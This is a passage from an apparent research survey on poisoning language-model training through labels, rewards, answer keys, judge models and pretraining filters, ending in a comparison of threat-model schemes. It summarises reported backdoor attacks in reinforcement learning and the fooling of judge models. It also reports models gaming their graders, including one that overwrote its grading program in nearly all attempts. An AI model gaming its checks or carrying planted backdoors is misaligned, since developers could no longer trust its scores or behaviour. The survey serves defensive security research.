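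The zeros for trimming in the first row are for a developer who knows there is no attack and sets K to 0. When the developer wrongly expected 30% of the labels to be false, trimming moved the policy by 0.018 and the softer version moved it by 0.007. If the developer guesses too low, the guarantee no longer applies. In a separate test with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each candidate policy with an honestly trained one, which a real developer would not have. Even so, the chosen K covered the actual number of flips in only 15 of 36 cases.

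## Who controls the label when a program or a model assigns it?

Annotators set preference labels one comparison at a time. In much other training, a program checks the model's answer against a key or a second model grades it, so no person sets the target for each example. An attacker who wants a false label in these cases has to influence the grader, the key it uses or the text it reads.

### How a reward enters training

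In instruction tuning, the model imitates a response that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own response and receives a reward, which is a score from a person, a program or another model. For a prompt x and a response y, a policy-gradient update moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log p(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that raises the response's probability fastest. The advantage A measures how much better the reward was than a baseline. The update makes the response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

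In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the rest of the group serves as the baseline. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, give the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If an attacker reverses all four rewards, the signs change and training pushes the model away from the right answer. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

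An attacker who controls only rewards is therefore more limited than one who writes pretraining text, because a reward acts only on responses the model has already written, while pretraining text can include sentences the model would never have produced. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies this to false answer keys. Training on a false key reinforces the mistake if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Otherwise, the model learns nothing useful from that question.

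### Reward poisoning before language models

In earlier research on reinforcement learning, agents choose an action in each state and receive a reward for it. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker replaces the reward rₜ at step t with rₜ + δₜ to make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looks for the smallest change in rewards that makes the chosen policy the only optimal one. This kind of reward poisoning is the counterpart of label flipping, since it leaves the states, the actions and the effects of the actions unchanged.

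The attack can require little change to the rewards because a good learner soon stops trying actions that earn low rewards. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) analyses an attacker who changes the rewards only for actions other than the desired ones, so the attacker intervenes less and less often as the agent stops trying them. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, with unbounded rewards, a total change that grows roughly as √T is enough for an attack over T steps. Ignoring constants, that is 100 units over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the average change per step falls tenfold.

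If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change only rewards is not guaranteed to succeed. If the action the attacker wants earns 0 without tampering, the attacker cannot push the alternatives below it, and raising its reward would mean tampering every time the agent chose it. Rewards for language models are often bounded in this way, but these theorems concern agents that learn about a set of states, so they do not directly show how much tampering it would take to poison a language model.

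Attackers can also plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers a developer who trains a robot in someone else's simulator. The simulator's owner planted a backdoor this way, and it carried over to a real robot.

### False answers in the key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's answers. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it runs tests. The label therefore depends on both the reference answer or tests and the program that applies them, and different people may control each. Someone who publishes a training dataset can write both the questions and the reference answers. This resembles the power of a dirty-label attacker, but a false reference answer can reinforce only an answer that the model already gives.

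Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were all wrong and came from the model's own mistakes. Its accuracy ended 8–10 points below that of a model trained on correct answers, and was about the same as when the program rewarded any answer in the right format. When only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct answers.

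*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct references with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models performed about as well as they did after clean training when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with 70% of the references wrong, while a Llama model got worse with 50% wrong. An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy would therefore often have to falsify a large share of the references.

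Random reference answers did more harm. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training with them left accuracy 6.7–27.8 points lower than before. This is surprising if a false answer matters only when the model produces it, because a model would rarely match a random number. The few matches may have done the harm by rewarding guessing.

Real keys contain many errors even without an attacker. Zhu and Kang corrected a random sample of 600 database queries from a public training set and found mistakes in 372 (62%). Training on the original sample instead of the corrected one lowered accuracy by 5–12 points across five models. All these experiments measured general accuracy and did not test whether an attacker could teach a model one particular wrong answer, as targeted poisoning does to an image classifier.

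### Faulty tests and rules

Random errors in test results do surprisingly little damage in some settings. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of responses, which reverses all the advantages. The average advantage is then

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

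At p = 0.3, the average still points in the right direction with 40% of its original strength. The model's average score on held-out problems was about two points lower than with correct results, and it fell sharply once p reached 0.4. Smaller losses are hard to measure because the held-out set had only 90 problems. Reversing results for individual responses instead of whole groups seemed to do more harm at the same rate, but most of those comparisons used only one or two runs.

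A weak test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on a public set of coding tasks with about three tests per task and with about 105 stricter ones. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the weaker tests, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. About half of the programs that passed only the weaker tests were wrong. However, the model had made the same mistakes before training, and they did not become more common over 400 steps. The main model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger one might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

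Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) had a checker accept every response that contained a certain word, even if the arithmetic was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, clean training reached 85.6% accuracy. With "Certainly" as the word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and with "python" it ended at 0.6%. In the "python" case, the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Accuracy collapsed even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

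Someone who can change the checking rule can do more than someone who reverses the same number of rewards at random, because the rule applies to every later response and training leads the model towards the responses that the rule wrongly accepts. The model may even gain control of the label. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model could overwrite the program that graded it. A small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the coding problems.

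Earlier training data can make a model more likely to cheat its grader. In another experiment in the survey, six models first learned from worked examples, and 1.2% of these examples showed a model cheating its grader. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Whoever supplies such examples can influence how the model later obtains rewards without setting any rewards.

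### Backdoors with honest rewards

An attacker may not need a false reward, because a checker usually examines only part of a response. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems and did not change the checking program. The backdoor was meant to make a model give harmful answers when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The table shows how often the models trained on mathematics gave harmful answers when the trigger was present.

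| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Results for science and code were similar. The abstract gives an average safety loss of 73%, which is more than the main results show. Across all three subjects, the share of harmful answers rose by about 55 percentage points on average. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and solved as many problems, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

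The program rewarded correct final answers, as its designers intended, but the reward also applied to everything else in the response. An attacker who writes prompts can use this to reward behaviour that the program never checks. A correct label did not protect the model, as was also true in the attacks that changed only instructions.

In some projects, outsiders can write the responses as well. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised GRPO, where several participants generate responses, share them and train on the combined set. Each participant scores all the responses with the same honest reward function. One participant in four was malicious and shared responses that earned a high reward but contained unwanted material.

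The honest participants' models soon produced that material themselves. An irrelevant phrase appeared in nearly all their responses after about 40 rounds. A false sum appeared in about 90% of relevant cases, and an unwanted code library in more than half of programs. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of responses. The models in the main tests had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Two defences stopped every attack except the one on response length. One defence checks whether the shared model would plausibly have written a response, so it suits projects in which everyone trains the same model. The other has a language model read the whole response. Long answers were harder to filter because an honest participant might have written them too.

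### When random rewards raise the score

Training does not always depend closely on correct rewards, so an attacker who makes them random may not prevent the model from improving. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewards for wrong answers also produced large gains.

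Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a response's probability. They argue that clipping can still strengthen behaviour that is already common in the model. This model often reasoned by writing code without running it, which is associated with better answers in this model family. The share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often did not improve under the same rewards.

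Several replies questioned whether the model had learned anything. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen but traced them to contamination, meaning the model had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which models received the first 60% of each problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that such training activates memorised answers.

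Qwen's score before training may also have been too low. Its accuracy depends heavily on the format of the prompt, so training may partly have taught the model to handle the test format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does, since changing the prompt requires no training.

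Zhu and Kang checked the "incorrect" reference answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 16.4% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. These errors don't explain the gains from random rewards, which used no reference answers.

Contamination may not explain everything either. Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help outside contaminated settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model random rewards for responses to strings of random tokens. When each string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone had a very different effect. The instruction seems to have brought out an ability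 the model already had, and some of the random updates then strengthened it.

These results limit what an attacker can expect from corrupting rewards. Replacing rewards with random numbers may slow one model down, ruin another and raise a third model's test score. The effect depends on the model's existing behaviour and on the prompts, and an attacker who controls only the rewards controls neither. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has to reward it consistently, and the model has to produce it at least occasionally.

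The results also show that corrupted rewards can be hard to notice. A developer who watched only Qwen's score on MATH-500 would have seen most of the expected improvement and might have concluded that the rewards were sound. Testing on problems written after the model's pretraining would be a better check.

### When another model does the grading

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use a language model or a reward model to judge the response. A dishonest annotator can influence a reward model through the preference labels used to train it. Whoever writes the response also has some influence over the judgment, because the response is part of the judging model's input. Similarly, whoever makes a picture has some influence over the pseudo-label or caption that a model assigns to it.

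Judges make mistakes even on ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One reward model erred mainly by being too strict, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

A writer who controls only the response can sometimes obtain a false label, because responses designed to mislead a judge can raise its error rate much further. In one set of tests in the survey, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5 72B did so 66.8% of the time. The averages for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, were 14.6% and 6.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better, but the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer.

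During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the responses that the judge labels. In one experiment with a judge that answered only yes or no, training collapsed in five of ten runs because the model discovered worthless responses that the judge accepted. Training the judge on known cases reduced its average number of mistakes per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found responses that the improved judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

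Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. Nine leading models together provided about as much independent information as two. The quality of a single judge matters a lot. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict test results instead of running the tests. The trained model's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. They tried each judge only once, and the judges differed in more than accuracy.

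In these experiments, either researchers looking for weaknesses or the model in training produced the misleading text. An outsider who writes a forum post or web page that a judge grades is in a similar position to the researchers. But the tests used answers to set questions, so their error rates do not directly apply to a judge that sorts web pages.

### Labels that return to pretraining

Developers also use graders to filter web pages. They commonly train a small classifier on examples of good text, score every page with it and discard those below a threshold. The score determines whether the model trains on a page, but doesn't change any training target on it. A page's author can influence that page's score through the text, and whoever supplies the classifier's training examples can influence the scores of all pages.

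In Graf and colleagues' study, rewording poisoned comments did not significantly help them get past the filters, which is some evidence on how much a writer can influence the label. Someone who writes a whole page would probably have more influence than someone who adds a comment, but the study did not test that or an attack on the filters' own training data.

Some training methods keep the score and show it to the model. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored segments of text automatically, for example for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one. They trained small language models on the tagged text and then used the "good" tag when generating. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ and tag g, the loss is

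L = −[ log p(x₁ | g) + log p(x₂ | g, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | g, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

The page's author still writes every target, but the grader now determines part of the context. Suppose an attacker publishes pages with a trigger followed by gibberish, and the grader tags them all as bad. The model then trains on the gibberish only after the "bad" tag, which the developer never uses when generating text. The backdoor might stay confined to that tag, or it might spread to the "good" tag because the model uses the same weights for both. An attacker who could get the pages tagged as good would avoid this obstacle, so label control would be useful again even though the training is self-supervised.

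An author could also try to write the tag into the page. Developers can prevent this by reserving a token for the tag and making sure ordinary text never produces it. The author would then have to influence the grader.

Source metadata, such as a page's web address or date, can also serve as a tag. The crawler records the address, so an author cannot just claim to be writing for a respected encyclopedia. But they can edit that encyclopedia shortly before a snapshot, post a comment on a well-known site or buy an expired domain. Once their text is on the site, it gets the site's address regardless of its quality or wording, whereas misleading a judge depends on what the text says.

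Research on getting text into training data shows that some of these routes exist, but not how much a trusted address would strengthen an attack. The pretraining experiments by Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues did not include quality tags or addresses in the model's input, so they provide no evidence on whether a "bad" tag would contain a backdoor or whether a trusted address would help it spread.

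## Should threat models keep, drop or replace label control?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and developers use it to decide what to protect. For an image classifier, it makes sense to ask whether the attacker can set labels, because the people who make the pictures usually don't label them. For a language model, the answer depends on the stage of training. A threat model could drop the question, keep it for the stages that have a separate label, or replace it with more precise questions.

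### NIST's two lists

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' capabilities separately for predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. NIST publishes this taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control: inserting or modifying training examples | listed | listed |
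| Model control: changing the model's parameters | listed | listed |
| Query access: sending inputs to the model and seeing its outputs | listed | listed |
| Testing data control: altering the inputs of a finished model | listed | – |
| Source code control: altering the training software | listed | – |
| Label limit: having no control over labels | listed | – |
| Resource control: altering documents that the model reads in use | – | listed |

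Of the six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, only the label limit is a restriction rather than a power. An attacker who controls training data can set its labels unless the threat model adds a label limit. This limit is defined for supervised learning.

The taxonomy's index, which gives each attack a code, follows the same division. Data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning have the same codes under both kinds of AI, while clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors appear only under predictive AI. Vassilev, the lead author, says in a presentation that the index should help companies build products that check compliance, and a product that followed it would have no code for a clean-label attack on instruction tuning. However, the index is weaker evidence than the lists because, according to the taxonomy's web page, the page where it begins contains an error that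 NIST plans to correct.

The previous edition, NIST (2024), also had a label limit for predictive AI and none for generative AI. But it stated that fine-tuning may be vulnerable to poisoning by attackers with the capabilities it described for predictive AI, which include the label limit. The 2025 edition's passage on training-time attacks omits that statement. The 2025 edition appears to be current, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still listed it in January 2026.

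Neither edition argues that label control is irrelevant to generative models. The 2025 edition introduces its list of capabilities with "include", so the list may not be complete. Vassilev and colleagues also reproduce a diagram of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. In the diagram, pretraining on internet text comes first, supervised fine-tuning then uses "labeled" responses, and reward modelling is "binary classification" on human comparisons. They describe fine-tuning in their glossary as often supervised. By their own definitions, a label limit could apply to at least two of the diagram's four stages.

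### The case for dropping it

The generative list can be read as implying that "training data control" is enough, although Vassilev and colleagues do not state this.

In pretraining, limiting control over labels would not restrict an attacker who writes the data, because self-supervised training generates what NIST's glossary calls "implicit labels" from that data.

The single term also covers the later stages. A preference label is part of a training example, so a contractor who reverses one has modified the training data. Leaving out a separate entry for labels therefore doesn't exclude any attacker from the threat model.

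Dropping the term could also prevent false confidence, because a developer who writes "the attacker cannot set labels" may conclude that poisoning will be difficult. Attackers have planted backdoors by rewriting only instructions, and others have done so in reinforcement learning while the checking program gave correct rewards. It may be safer to assume that anyone who can edit the data can change any part of it.

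A developer who applies that assumption to annotators would prepare for invented trigger phrases, which an annotator who cannot write text has no way to insert. The developer might also overlook a bias towards longer answers, which that annotator could easily introduce.

### The case for keeping it where labels are separate

The 2024 edition comes closest to this position because of its remark about fine-tuning. Kusaka and colleagues also follow it in practice when they study dishonest annotators, as do Wan and colleagues when they run one attack with both true and false labels. None of them proposes it as a general rule for threat models.

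The main argument for asking about labels at each stage of training is that label control depends on the stage, whereas NIST divides attacks by the kind of AI system. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on labelled film reviews, and an attacker can write reviews but not labels. NIST's predictive list includes this restriction as a label limit, but its generative list has no such entry. Asking about labels at each stage avoids this inconsistency.

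Limiting an attacker to true labels can also greatly increase the amount of data they must poison. Fendley and colleagues report that a text attack by Zeng and colleagues reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the data with false labels, but needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, with true labels. They add that several defences look for a mismatch between content and label, and so do poorly when the labels are true. A developer therefore needs to know whether to expect an attacker who controls labels before choosing a defence.

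NIST's label limit describes an attacker who cannot set labels, but there is no matching limit for an attacker who cannot write content. The glossary does describe label flipping as an attack by someone who can change only labels, yet that restriction is not on either list of capabilities. A threat model could fix this by adding a "content limit". It would then cover attackers who can only write content, only set labels, do both or do neither.

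Even those four kinds would group together two different attackers. One posts pictures for annotators to sort, and the other buys an expired domain whose old captions the dataset has stored. Both can write content but not labels, but only the domain's buyer can create a false pair, by replacing the images that the stored captions describe.

### The case for replacing it

Fendley and colleagues say that terms from classification research are "not fully equipped for generative LLM settings". Their threat model defines an attack by four things: which examples the attacker poisons, how the trigger changes them, what the poisoned model should do, and how the attack reaches the victim. They treat "clean label" as a measured property of the attack, like its success rate and persistence, rather than as a limit on the attacker.

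This separates the two older meanings of the term and keeps the one about how the poison looks to a person. But the framework keeps its separate functions for the content x and the label y, here T and ℓ:

(x, y) → (T(x), ℓ(y))

For a label flip, T(x) = x, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The formula describes the change to the data but not who was able to make it. A dishonest annotator and a dataset's publisher could produce the same flipped example, though the publisher could also have changed the content. The framework also defines the poisoned examples as a subset of the original dataset, which does not easily fit an attacker who publishes new pages. So although Fendley and colleagues support replacing the old vocabulary, their framework does not replace label control with a finer description of access.

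Four questions would give that description:

- Who writes the input?
- Who writes the target?
- Who pairs them, and when?
- Who can check whether they fit?

Neither NIST nor Fendley and colleagues classify attackers this way. The first three answers determine which combinations of input and target an attacker can get into the data, and we can write those combinations as a set R:

| Attacker | R |
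|---|---|
| Someone who posts pictures for an honest annotator h | (x, h(x)) for any picture x |
| Buyer of a domain with a stored caption t | (x, t) for any picture x |
| Author of pretraining text | (c, t) for any context c and any next token t |
| Annotator who compares answers | (q, A) or (q, B) for each comparison q that the developer assigns |

The first two sets differ because the annotator labels the attacker's picture after seeing it, while the stored caption was written before the picture existed.

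Checking does not change R, but it affects which of these combinations reach the model. A reviewer can reject a frog captioned "banana" but has no clear reason to reject an unusual name for a cat.

Answering these questions takes work, because six kinds of training data need 24 answers instead of six, and some answers change whenever the developer hires a new supplier or reorders the steps. A standards agency can publish one general term for all developers, but it cannot answer these questions for all of them.

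The questions also do not cover an attacker who only chooses which examples to keep. In preference training, this was enough to give models a new trait. Fendley and colleagues say that poisoning by deleting examples needs more study. A threat model may therefore need a fifth question about who selects the data.

### Which attackers does each scheme separate?

The table compares two attackers for each kind of training data. "Drop" uses only training data control. "Keep" adds NIST's label limit wherever a stage has a separate label, and "Replace" uses the four questions about writing, pairing and checking.

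| Training data | Attackers to compare | Drop | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A page's author; the supplier of a teacher model whose predictions replace the page's tokens as targets | merges | merges | separates |
| Unlabelled images | A publisher who knows what class each picture shows; one who does not | merges | merges | merges |
| Image-text pairs | A page's owner, who sets picture and caption; a domain's buyer, who can replace only the picture | merges | separates, if a caption counts as a label | separates |
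| Instruction data | A publisher of complete pairs; a user whose prompts other people answer | merges | separates | separates |
| Preferences | An annotator who only picks the better answer; a user who writes the prompt and then votes | merges | merges | separates |
| Rewards | The author of the problems; the author of the answer key | merges | separates | separates |

A threat model can merge two attackers without harm if the same defence works against both, but that is not the case for the image-text pairs. A dataset's maker can store a fingerprint of each picture to detect when someone buys a domain and replaces the picture. This would not help against a page's owner whose picture and caption were false from the start.

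A threat model that keeps label control can't distinguish between the attackers who target pretraining text, because pretraining is classed as a stage without labels even when a teacher model supplies the targets. It also can't distinguish between the two attackers who target preference data, since neither is limited in the labels they can choose. Specifying limits on content would distinguish these two, because only one of them, the user, can write prompts.

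The attackers on unlabelled images have the same access but differ in what they know. NIST's taxonomy already has a separate category for attacker knowledge, and the difference belongs there. Listing it as a capability would blur the useful distinction between knowledge and capability.

The table also leaves out an attacker who can edit the checking program that assigns rewards. This attacker would have fit naturally under source code control, which NIST's 2024 edition listed for generative AI but the 2025 edition does not.

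### A contractor who clicks and an author who publishes

A contractor who compares answers for an AI company might only be able to click "A is better" or "B is better" on comparisons the company chooses. A web author has no access to the company but can publish pages that its crawler may collect.

**Under "Drop"**, both have training data control, so the company would protect its training data. For poisoned web data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend filtering and cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. A dataset's publisher releases the hashes, and the company checks its download against them. The check catches a page that changed after the publisher collected it, but not one that was already poisoned. NIST's 2024 edition warned that the method may not scale well to some large datasets.

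These measures would not stop the contractor. The hashes would match because nobody had altered the comparisons, and a text filter would find nothing because the contractor wrote no text. The company would have to distinguish between text and labels to choose a useful defence.

**Under "Keep"**, the company would see that the contractor controls labels and could ask a second annotator to repeat some of the comparisons. If honest annotators have an 88% chance of choosing the better answer in each comparison, two of them would disagree on about 42 of 200. If the contractor reversed every label, the two sets of labels would disagree on about 158. Reversing only a tenth of the labels would produce about 54 disagreements, but a careless, honest contractor could produce as many. If the answers were equally good, there would be about 100 disagreements whether or not the contractor cheated.

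It is less clear what the company should write for the web author. "No label control" is accurate in that pretraining has no separate labels, but it makes the author seem weaker than the contractor. "Label control" describes the author's power better, but it might lead the company to look for an annotation process to secure when none exists.

Under "Replace", the company would see that the contractor sets the target but does not write the input or choose the comparison. It could assign comparisons at random and limit how many each contractor judges. It could also pair answers of similar length, so that contractors have less opportunity to reward length.

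The web author writes both the input and the target, and pairs them. The company can have a teacher model supply the targets, have a model rewrite the pages, or control when its crawler collects them. None of these measures involves checking annotators.

The difference also matters if one person has both roles. A contractor cannot teach the model to recommend a brand that none of the answers mentions, but if they also write web pages, those pages might get the model to mention the brand occasionally, and they could then prefer the answers that do. This attack is inferred from how preference training works; the studies of preference poisoning did not test it. A company that examined each stage separately could miss it under any of the three schemes, unless it also recorded who had access to more than one stage.
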